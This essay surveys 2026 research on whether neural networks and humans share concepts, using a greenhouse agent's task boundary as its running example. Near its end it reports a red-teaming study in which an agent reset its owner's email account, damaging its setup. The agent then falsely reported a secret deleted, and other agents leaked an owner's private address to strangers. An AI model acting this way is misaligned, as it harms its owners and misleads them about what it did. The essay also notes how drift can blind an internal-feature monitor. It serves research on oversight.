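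Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that such evidence can't settle what a network represents. They rely on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever you see a dog, and sometimes when you see a horse in bad light. The causes of the state don't settle whether it stands for dogs or for dogs and badly lit horses. They also don't settle why it should stand for the dog rather than the pattern of light that the dog reflects.

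Some answers tie the meaning of a state to its function, so that a state stands for dogs if its job is to guide behaviour towards dogs. In older versions the job came from evolution, which would leave AI systems without any representations. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which a state can also get its job through learning and feedback. Researchers would therefore have to work out what a network represents by looking at what the rest of the network does with a state and how the state contributes to success or failure in a task.

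*Reality and Practice* (2026) makes the related objection that the mathematics behind the Platonic reading only compares relations between representations, so the claim about an underlying reality goes beyond the mathematics. The paper offers an alternative, based on Wittgenstein's later work, that treats categories as useful compressions.

The disjunction problem also affects natural latents. If "the air is warm" and "the thermometers read high" carry the same information in all ordinary data, the theorem can't separate them. To find out which one the agent's order is tied to, an operator would have to test a case in which only one is true, such as a lamp heating a thermometer in cool air, and watch what the agent does.

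### The greenhouse order under each view

If concepts mainly reflect the world, an operator can expect any capable agent with the right sensors to be able to express "the air temperature in the greenhouse", regardless of how its developers trained it. The operator would still have to find the concept inside the agent.

If shared concepts mainly reflect human data, the operator can still rely on an agent built on a model that learned from human texts and photographs, but that could change if developers train their systems differently. A controller that learned only from heater settings, thermometer readings and a power meter might model the whole site as a set of places that store heat and leak it to each other. It could probably express the operator's concept of air temperature, since it has the same readings, but nothing in its data marks where the operator's property ends and the neighbour's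 begins.

If an agent's goals mostly determine which concepts it forms, the risk of poor concepts is greatest for things outside its task domain. An agent rewarded only for the indoor temperature has little reason to form good concepts of the neighbour's hot water, which it has been ordered to leave alone. Developers could counter this by also training the agent to predict things that its task doesn't depend on.

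Concepts may also differ in how much they depend on the observer. Yudkowsky, who is generally pessimistic about shared concepts, would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but he doubts that it would have a concept like "easy to understand", which partly describes the mind that uses it. A commenter under *The Plan* made the same point about "love" and "humour". Wentworth has estimated at least an 85% chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he is less sure about human values themselves. An order to leave the air outside the glass alone would therefore be more reliable than an order to avoid effects that the neighbours would mind.

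## Do separately trained AI systems arrive at the same concepts?

If most concepts come from the world, separately trained networks should end up with similar ones. Researchers test this by comparing the networks' representations. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that one of its layers computes for it, so a photograph of a greenhouse might become a list of several hundred numbers. Researchers check whether inputs that have similar lists in one network also have similar lists in the other. They don't compare the two networks' lists number by number, because the lists can differ in length and the tenth number in one has no reason to match the tenth in the other.

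This captures the geometry of the representations, meaning how far apart different inputs lie. The geometry only partly shows whether a network has a particular concept.

### Two measures of similarity

Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) takes each input in a test set and finds the k other inputs closest to it in each network. The score is the share of these neighbours that the networks have in common:

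mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here n is the number of inputs and N_A(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of input i in network A. Suppose A processes four photographs, B processes their captions, and k is 1.

| Input | Nearest neighbour in A | Nearest neighbour in B |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | Shed | Tomato |
| Shed | Greenhouse | Greenhouse |
| Tomato | Lemon | Lemon |
| Lemon | Tomato | Tomato |

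The networks agree on three of the four inputs, so mKNN is 0.75. Two unrelated networks would score 0.33 on average, because a random choice among three candidates is right a third of the time.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole layout of the inputs. Put A's representations in a table X with a row for each input and a column for each number, and subtract each column's average. Do the same for B to get Y. Then

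CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two layouts are the same apart from rotation and overall size.

Suppose A represents each input by a single number, which is 1 for the two buildings and −1 for the two fruits. B has the same number plus a second one, which is 1 for the pale things (greenhouse and lemon) and −1 for the darker ones. Then CKA is 16 / (4 × 5.66) ≈ 0.71. If B's second number were ten times larger, CKA would drop to 0.01, yet B would still distinguish buildings from fruits exactly as A does. The entropy H(A's concept | B's representation) is zero in both cases, so a low score doesn't show that a concept is missing. Real scores fall somewhere between such low values and 1. A score of exactly 1 is much more informative, because anything you can read off one network's representations of the test inputs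 you can then read off the other's.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models. They measured mKNN between the two kinds of network with k = 10 and kept the highest score over all pairs of layers. Language models that were better at predicting text, or at tests of common sense and arithmetic, agreed more with the vision networks. Huh and colleagues took this as evidence that networks converge on one representation of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. They named the hypothesis after Plato, who held that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms.

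Shared training data may explain some of this convergence. The dispute in 2026 was mostly about how much convergence there is to explain.

### How much agreement comes from chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without having more in common. The effect depends on the measure. For mKNN, the chance level is k/(n − 1) regardless of network size, or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

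The chance level of CKA grows with a network's width, which is the length of its lists. A wide network has many columns, and some of them will match the other network's columns by accident. If you shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, the average CKA is

√(PR_A × PR_B) / (n − 1)

as *From Plato to Aristotle* puts it. PR, the participation ratio, is the number of dimensions a network effectively uses. In the example with buildings and fruits, PR is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the average after shuffling is 0.47, not far below the actual score of 0.71. With 1,024 inputs, two networks that each use 100 dimensions score about 0.10 by chance, and two that use 500 score about 0.49.

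Having more layers adds to the problem. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the best-matching pair will score higher by chance alone in the deeper networks.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which caption goes with which picture. They use the same shuffle for every layer and record the best score over all layer pairs each time. The threshold τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the real score, or zero if s is below τ.

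They applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model, using the 1,024 pictures from the original study. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only distances between close neighbours showed no alignment after the correction. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

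Shared neighbours are mildly encouraging for a task boundary. They suggest that both networks group greenhouses with other buildings, but they don't indicate where either network would draw the line between a greenhouse and a glass porch.

### Larger test sets and stricter distances

In a set of 1,024 varied pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If the set contains only one other car, any network that can recognize cars will choose it as a car's nearest neighbour. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the 1,024 inputs but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million captioned pictures. For one vision network and one language model, mKNN with k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many candidates, the vision network might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model might pick a caption about the same model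 of car. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets.

The overlap held steady when the number of neighbours compared grew with the set, at one for every hundred candidates. Koepke and colleagues concluded that vision and language networks share broad categories but organize the details differently. They compare the networks to animals that rely on different senses, such as a tick that senses heat and a bat that senses echoes.

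Because captions can leave out most of what is in a picture, Koepke and colleagues tested longer ones, up to 500 words, for pictures from 1,000 categories. Agreement improved but stopped rising after 100 to 250 words. At that point, CKA had reached 83–92% of its level between two vision networks, but a measure of whether networks rank all pairs of pictures by distance in the same order had reached only 51–58%. The ranking measure was higher within single categories, at 77–85%, which is some evidence against the view that the differences are mostly in the details.

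The original trend may also be weakening. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. Among the most recent ones, those with higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed more with vision networks. On the two older measures of language ability, the trend partly continued.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) challenges the comparison behind the Aristotelian hypothesis. That comparison sets a local measure that ignores exact distances (mKNN) against a global one that uses them (CKA), so either property could explain the difference in results. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs, this score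 also rose with network size after calibration, and it closely followed mKNN (rank correlation 0.968).

Next they added distances back to both scores by weighting each shared neighbour or link by exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ), where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two networks and τ sets the tolerance (it is not Gröger's threshold). With τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one network than in the other gets a weight of 0.39. On average, mKNN kept 39% of its value at this setting and the tree score kept 35%. At τ = 0.01, both kept less than 6%. The scores also rose less steeply with network size as the tolerance shrank. You and colleagues concluded that networks come to agree on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how closely they are related.

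Two systems can share a concept even when their distances agree less closely. In the example with buildings and fruits, B's distances change completely when its second number gets larger, but the shared concept remains.

### Tests of different strength

In October 2026 Dai Shi and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies seem to conflict because they apply tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. If two networks agree on all distances, they also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on each input's nearest neighbours. Agreement on neighbours guarantees neither of the others. Networks that agree on the order of distances also agree on spanning trees, but two networks can agree on neighbours without agreeing on spanning trees, and vice versa. Mathematicians call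 this kind of ordering a lattice. Under Shi and colleagues' Lattice Representation Hypothesis, what two networks share is the set of tests they pass. The Platonic hypothesis is a claim about agreement at the top of the lattice, where the tests are strongest, but the evidence for it comes from weaker tests near the bottom.

They then traced each of the 2026 results to the test behind it. Koepke's larger sets make the neighbour test stricter, because the ten nearest of 15 million candidates are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. Shi and colleagues measured this effect on sets that grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures. Each time the set doubled, chance overlap would halve, while the measured overlap fell by about a third between vision and language networks, about 14% between two vision networks, and less than 1% between copies of one language model trained from different random starting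 points.

You's spanning trees capture less global structure than they appear to. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language networks shared. There were more of the remaining shared links than chance would predict, but they showed no clear trend with model size.

Gröger's correction depends on taking the best score over all pairs of layers, and the best score expected by chance can grow faster with network size than the actual best score. The table shows the rank correlation between CKA and language model size in four model families. A value of 1 means that every larger model scored higher.

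| Model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth instead, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. They concluded that global convergence remains an open question. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, so their correlations could easily be due to chance.

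Another of their results is a problem for every side. The original study clipped extreme values before comparing representations. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in mKNN, which everyone had treated as the reliable measure, went from 0.84 to −0.92.

They also studied a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The reconstructing part, W, can undo any reversible change V to the compressed representation h, because (Vh, WV⁻¹) gives exactly the same output as (h, W). Training on more data therefore doesn't determine the geometry of h. Without weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs of separately trained networks at each training set size agreed on distances, CKA or neighbours within the tolerance set in advance. With weight decay,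 agreement became reliable from 4,096 training examples. Without the penalty, the networks extract the same information but arrange it differently, so they would fail all these geometric tests even though each network's concepts could be expressed in the other's.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between two trained models and 0.864 between models with the same designs but random weights. Overlap between neighbours was also lower for trained models (0.435) than for random ones (0.592).

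Networks with random weights can score highly without having learned any concepts, so a high raw score isn't evidence of shared ones. They probably score highly because they have similar designs and receive the same text, and even random weights preserve much of the similarity between texts. This explanation works less well for pictures and captions, where the two networks receive different inputs.

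Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830), though the opposite was true for mathematics questions. This doesn't fit well with the idea that networks become alike because they get closer to the truth.

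They also looked for a concept that the models might share: whether the answer is going to be correct. A classifier trained on one model's representations predicted whether another model would be correct 66% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have given 62.9%, so the shared signal was weak. Removing the signal changed 1.5% of the answers in one version of the test and 5.5% in another. Information that can be read from a network may therefore have little influence on its behaviour. This would matter if an agent had a readable concept of "outside" that didn't affect its actions.

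### From shared neighbours to shared attributes

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a way to get from geometry to concepts. They suppose that every object has a small number of attributes and that a network represents it by adding up a direction for each one:

f(X) = A (Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + η

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes object X has, and it is the same for all networks. Each network has its own table of directions A, its own weights M(X) for how much each attribute matters, and its own error η. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each entry of Z by the matching entry of M.

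If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the errors are small, objects that share enough attributes will be close together in every network. The distances can still vary between networks because the weights differ. This would explain why networks agree more on neighbours than on distances. The agreement would then be a sign of shared attributes.

To test this, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, the feature-finding networks from the condensation tests, on the networks' representations. The sparse features often agreed more across networks than the original representations did, as the model predicts. They also found that language models and networks that represent texts agree more on common words than on rare ones. The disagreement seemed to be inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the disagreement.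 If this holds generally, "greenhouse" is a safer word for a task boundary than a rare legal term such as "easement".

This still compares collections of features, not single ones. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes an attempt to give several language models a common list of features. The method translates the models' representations into a shared format and trains a single sparse autoencoder on four models together, without labeling which model each input came from. It keeps the 32 most active features for each text. For any two models, the features active in both made up 59% to 61% of those active in either, or about 24 of each model's 32. A fifth model, not used to train the autoencoder, did equally well. One feature responded to numbers and another to nationalities in all the models shown.

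This is good evidence that a translation between the models exists, but weaker evidence that the models use the same features on their own, because translating into the shared format may have produced some of the similarity.

### Does one network have a single set of features?

It helps to know whether a method finds the same features twice in one network before using it to compare two networks. Paulo and Belrose found a 30% overlap between the features of autoencoders with different random starting points, but the figure depends partly on the type of autoencoder. An older type, which penalizes the total activity of the features, was more consistent across starting points than the newer type, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features.

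Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About half of the features reappeared almost every time, and about 10% almost never.

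Removing unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features often mentioned word fragments, while stable features more often corresponded to phrases or groups of related meanings. Training the autoencoders for longer reduced the instability, but about 8% of the features were still unstable after 10 billion words and word fragments.

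Unstable features differ between runs, but together they cover much the same directions each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 nearly every time, but the features they found in the plane differed between runs, with a reappearance rate of about 25%. There are many ways to choose axes for a plane, and nothing in the data favours one of them. But in GPT-2 the unstable features cover about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so the region that unstable features share across runs is not small.

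They also ran the same procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stable features disappeared. Reappearing features therefore distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, which raw CKA did not do in Usama and Chang's work. Automatic tests of whether a description fits a feature don't separate the two networks, because the random network's features also scored well on them.

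Sparse autoencoders can also reconstruct a network's activity about equally well without learning the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million words and word fragments. Those trained on five million reconstructed the activity almost as well as the reference. But for one model, only 2% of their features strictly matched those of the reference, and 29% did with 50 million.

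### Splitting and combining

The number of features in an autoencoder also affects which ones it finds. In one case, a small autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger one had separate features for base64 letters, base64 digits, and base64 that encodes ordinary characters. Researchers call this feature splitting.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autoencoders of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features, learn the same features. The test was to add features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If a feature improved the smaller one's reconstruction, the smaller one had lacked that information, and if it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller one already had the information in another form. Both cases were common, so the larger autoencoders had found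 new concepts as well as finer versions of old ones.

Some features in the larger autoencoders were combinations of simpler ones. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, an autoencoder with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two features. An autoencoder with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards having few active features, so it favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", although the combined features add no new information. To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They doubt that simply making autoencoders larger will ever produce a unique and complete list of basic features.

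Feature splitting is weak evidence about a network's own concepts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that sparse dictionary methods can't avoid splitting a concept that contains narrower ones. A network may well have a general concept of base64 even if no single feature in a large autoencoder corresponds to it.

A task boundary tied to a single feature could fail if a larger autoencoder splits that feature into narrower ones. Suppose an operator finds a feature that is active whenever the agent deals with a greenhouse. In a larger autoencoder, the corresponding feature might respond only to greenhouses in summer, with another for greenhouses in snow. A boundary tied to the summer feature would stop working in winter, although the agent's concept of a greenhouse had not changed. Eisenstat's agreement theorem suggests tying the boundary to the whole bundle of features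 with the concept's scope or a wider one.

### One network before and after more training

The studies above compare separate networks, or separate autoencoders for one network. None follows a concept in a single network as it continues to learn, which is the case that matters for an agent with a task boundary. But they show that comparing a network before and after further learning could easily mislead.

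Training a new autoencoder can make a concept seem to vanish from a network that hasn't changed. In GPT-2, an average feature failed to reappear in about a quarter of the autoencoders trained on the same network. If researchers trained one autoencoder before fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and another after it, about a quarter of the old features would be missing even if the fine-tuning had changed nothing. A concept can also seem to split if the second autoencoder is larger. Using one autoencoder for both versions of the network avoids these errors, though it could miss concepts that the network learned during fine-tuning.

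Further training can also change how a network represents a concept without removing it. Suppose one layer of the greenhouse agent's network computes two numbers. The first is 1 for places inside the task domain and −1 for places outside it, and the second is 1 by day and −1 by night. A monitor reads the first number. After more training, the layer replaces the first number with the sum of the two, and later layers subtract the second number to recover the first, so the agent behaves exactly as before. But the monitor now reads 0 both for inside places at night and for outside places by day, so it can't tell them apart. If the four combinations are equally common, CKA between the old and new representations is still 0.80, so a researcher who relied on that score might not suspect a problem.

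This is the same kind of reversible change that Shi and colleagues studied. Weight decay made separate training runs of their simple network agree, so it might also limit this sort of drift within a single run. They found similar agreement between networks trained to classify images. With weight decay, the numbers feeding the final layer had the same neighbours and nearly the same relative distances in all 96 pairs of networks trained on 250,000 images.

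Comparisons between models with and without fine-tuning also suggest that fine-tuning changes the geometry. In Usama and Chang's study, four language models without fine-tuning had an average CKA of 0.962 on the questions that all four got wrong. For the 14 fine-tuned models, the figure on the hardest questions was 0.897. Fine-tuning may have made the models less alike on hard questions, but the two groups differed in size and in how their questions were sorted. The figures also don't show whether any model lost a concept. To test that, researchers would need labelled examples of the concept, such as places that the operator has marked as inside or outside, and would have to check whether they can still read the labels off the network after fine-tuning.

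## Do AI systems and humans share concepts, including that of a task's limits?

The studies above compare networks with one another, but a task boundary needs agreement between an agent and its human operator. Networks could agree with each other and still all differ from people. The agent and operator have to agree about unclear cases as well as obvious ones, and the agent has to act on the boundary while it works.

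### Picking the odd one out

Psychologists often study how people group things by showing them three objects and asking which is least like the other two. The largest collection of such answers comes from 12,340 people, who gave 4.7 million answers about 1,854 everyday objects. From these, researchers can work out a set of dimensions, such as "food-related" or "red", and a weight for each object on each dimension. The similarity S of two objects is the sum, over all dimensions, of the product of their weights. For objects a, b and c, the probability that someone picks c is

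P(c) = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc))

Suppose the objects are a greenhouse, a shed and a tomato, and the dimensions are "building" and "to do with plants". The greenhouse has a weight of 1 on both dimensions, the shed only on "building", and the tomato only on "to do with plants". The formula gives a 42% chance that someone picks the shed as the odd one out, 42% for the tomato and 16% for the greenhouse. An agent with the same two concepts but twice the weights on "building" picks the tomato 94% of the time. Disagreement on this test can therefore mean that two agents have different concepts, or only that they weight the same concepts differently.

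People also disagree with each other. Even the best possible predictor would match an individual's answer only about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Some of this disagreement arises because the question doesn't specify in what respect the objects should be alike, so it doesn't show that people disagree about what a shed is.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put the same questions to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are now several generations old. ChatGPT-3.5 read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini saw pictures. The researchers derived 66 dimensions from each model's answers and compared them with 66 derived from people's answers. By a loose standard (a correlation above 0.2), people and both models shared 38 dimensions, including ones for animals, food and vehicles.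 By a stricter standard (above 0.4), 31 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's matched a human one.

Where the dimensions differed, people had some for colours such as red and black, which the models lacked. The models often made finer divisions by type, with separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, or for livestock and wild animals. The broad categories were still easy to recover from all three sets of dimensions. A simple classifier put 87% of objects into the right one of 18 categories using the human dimensions, 83% using ChatGPT's and 78% using Gemini's.

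Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied a similar method to VGG-16, an older network that classifies images. Its similarities between objects correlated with human ones at 0.55. One of its dimensions looked like "animal", but cages and wire mesh scored highly on it and some animals scored low. In ordinary photographs, this dimension would mostly match "animal", but an empty cage would show the difference. The network often picked the same odd one out as people but relied on different dimensions, usually visual ones where people relied on meaning, so matching answers are fairly weak evidence of matching concepts.

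### Broad and fine distinctions

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, asked 473 people to pick the odd one out in sets of pictures at three levels of difficulty. Five people judged each set. They measured human agreement by how often one person's choice matched the most common choice among the other four. They then compared the choices of several vision networks with the most common human choice, before and after extra training designed to make the networks more like people.

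| The three pictures | One person and the others | Original networks | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three different categories | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| All from one category | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89% | 70–94% | up to 93% |

The original networks did best when two pictures came from one category and the third came from another, for example two dogs and a fish. Muttenthaler and colleagues call this the class-boundary test, but the pictures are mostly clear examples of their categories, so it doesn't test borderline cases. The networks did worst at broad comparisons. One network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that handles both text and images, at best slightly outperformed the better vision networks.

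For the extra training, the researchers began with a network trained on pictures and their captions. They adjusted its representations to fit the human answers about everyday objects, which raised its accuracy on such questions from 44% to 62%. The adjustment could only stretch, rotate and shift the representations, which can't add information about a picture, so the network already had most of what it needed to group objects as people do. But it took many human answers to find out which parts of that information people use. The researchers then used the adjusted network to label ten million sets of three pictures, and trained the other networks on these labels.

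After this training, the networks matched the most common human choice on broad comparisons more often than an individual person did. This is of limited use for setting a task boundary, since an operator is one person and may have unusual views about what belongs to the job.

The training also changed which questions the networks were uncertain about. People take longer to answer when they are unsure. On broad comparisons, the correlations between the networks' uncertainty and people's response times ranged from −0.01 to 0.18 before the training and were about 0.5 after it. An agent that is uncertain about the same cases as its operator could ask the operator about them.

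### Typical cases and borderline cases

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a word has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where a single meaning has unclear boundaries. "Tall" is vague because no particular height makes a person tall. "Greenhouse" is both ambiguous and vague. An operator can specify the intended meaning in a sentence, but some borderline cases, such as glass porches or plastic tunnels, will remain unsettled.

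In classic psychology experiments, people rated an orange as a typical fruit and a squash as a poor example, and they were more certain that a dress is clothing than that a sticking plaster is. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared such ratings for 1,049 items in 34 categories with the representations of those items in more than 40 language models. They sorted each model's representations into groups and scored how well the groups matched the human categories, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. At their best layers, the models scored about 0.55. But the distance between an item and its category's name in a model's representations correlated only weakly with how typical people found the item (below 0.2 for most models).

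The result on typicality may partly come from the method, because Shani and colleagues measured distances between the models' representations and didn't ask the models for ratings. Du and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen2-VL, an image-and-text model, and found that its answers correlated at 0.70 with human similarity judgements but its distances at only 0.42. For the language model Llama 3.1, the figures were almost equal (0.51 and 0.49). Shani and colleagues also couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5, whose representations aren't public. For systems that rely on distances, such as search engines that look for similar texts, the mismatch matters whatever its cause. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) asked 115 people which of two pairs of words or pictures was more alike, and found that 12 widely used distance-based models agreed with them only partly.

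Shani and colleagues also followed the language model OLMo-7B through its training. Its groups came to resemble the human categories within the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. Over the next 400,000 steps, the resemblance improved slowly, while the layer where it was strongest moved from the 29th to the 23rd. So a network can keep its broad categories while the layer where they are easiest to read changes.

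*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* compared leading models with expert lexicographers at deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the very fine senses of the dictionary database WordNet, the experts' kappa was 0.60 with each other and 0.55 with the models, so the models' shortfall was small compared with the experts' own disagreement. When the researchers merged the fine senses into broader ones, the models came within the range of the experts' disagreement, although this depended on which list of broad senses they used. If a task boundary relies on such a fine distinction, the operator's colleagues might not agree about it either.

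*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) describes a comparison closer to judging an agent's plans. Fifty people, five per scenario, and the model Claude Opus 4.5 scored how AI systems had behaved in a set of scenarios. The model's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human scores, and the researchers considered the model a good judge. But when they converted the scores into "pass", "borderline" and "fail", the model and the people agreed only 70% of the time. The scores differed by about half a point on average, which is often enough to change a case's category.

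Some arithmetic shows how strong agreement on a scale can go with weaker agreement about a line. Suppose two judges' scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, and both judges draw the line in the middle. They put a case on the same side with probability

P(same side) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.84 this is 82%, and for r = 0.2, the upper end for most models in the typicality comparison, it is 56%, little better than chance. These figures are low because the calculation assumes that many cases lie close to the line. Most of a greenhouse agent's possible plans are probably far from it, and the agent and the operator would nearly always agree about those. But for the few plans near the line, even a correlation of 0.84 is a weak safeguard.

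Asking several models whether a plan is within the task wouldn't necessarily help, because their agreement could reflect what the models have in common and not what the operator meant. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models to name a member of a category, such as a precious stone or a carpenter's tool, and compared the answers with published records of what people say first. In the 14 categories with full human records, the models' most common answer got 75% of their votes, while people's most common answer got 34% of theirs. The two answers matched in only 5 of the 14 categories, although 92% of the models' votes went to something that at least one person had also said.

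### Concepts that one side lacks

An agent may also have concepts that people have never formed. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. The researchers searched the program's internal representations for concepts that explained its choice of moves. They kept only those that another network could learn from examples and that human games didn't already seem to contain. Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and all four did better afterwards on new positions of the same kind.

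This is encouraging for translation between humans and machines, because AlphaZero learned without human games and experts could still pick up something it had found. The researchers could also teach the concepts through examples, without a word for each one. But they had already discarded any concept that another network couldn't learn, so the result doesn't show that all of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable. Chess is also unusually favourable, because the player and the program see exactly the same board. And a grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move hasn't necessarily acquired its concept, since two systems can make the same choices for different reasons, as Mahner and colleagues found with pictures.

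To set a task boundary, an operator has to convey concepts to the agent. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) examined how well words can do this. For 65 concepts, many of them related to identity and social groups, the models' grasp levelled off, and the researchers concluded that explaining these concepts fully to current models may not be possible. Earlier studies had measured human agreement on 37 of the 65, and people agreed moderately or highly on 76% of those. People can therefore share a concept that they may be unable to explain fully to a model. Such studies also existed for 679 concepts on which the models hadn't hit a limit, and people agreed poorly on 53% of them. The models' limits therefore don't just follow human disagreement, though the researchers stress that other kinds of models might have different limits.

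Many words in a task boundary are abstract, such as "permission", "property" and "harm". *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 language models by having them list the properties and situations that abstract words bring to mind, using the same instructions psychologists had given to people. It found that the models anchored the meaning of these words differently than people did.

People who work together also develop shorthand, and an operator might use it to state a boundary ("just do the usual beds"). According to *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people develop such conventions with other people, and language models with other models, but people and models don't develop them with each other. In one experiment, 142 people played a communication game with either a person or an AI model. Instructing the model to write more like a human made its messages shorter and more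 accurate, and 59% of its partners believed it was human. But the overlap between its vocabulary and its partner's didn't rise significantly, so a model that writes like a person may still not have learned an operator's shorthand.

### What agents did with other people's email

The comparisons so far concern what AI systems represent or how they judge. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed what agents do. They gave several agents each a computer, an email account, long-term memory and an owner to work for. Over two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. Some agents ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and others on Claude Opus 4.6.

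A researcher gave an agent called Ash, which she didn't own, a made-up password and asked it to keep it secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it looked for other ways and eventually suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then deleted its email setup, which had taken a long time to install, and its owner had to restore it by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website, which the reset hadn't affected.

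The plan damaged something Ash should have left alone and didn't achieve its purpose. Ash could have suggested a much smaller solution, which was for the researcher to change her password. Shapira and colleagues think Ash didn't understand that the reset would also cut off its owner. They compare this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI of specifying what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged.

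Two other agents, Mira and Doug, ran commands, transferred files and disclosed information for people who weren't their owner. They usually refused only requests that looked openly suspicious. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with its owner for a stranger, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process.

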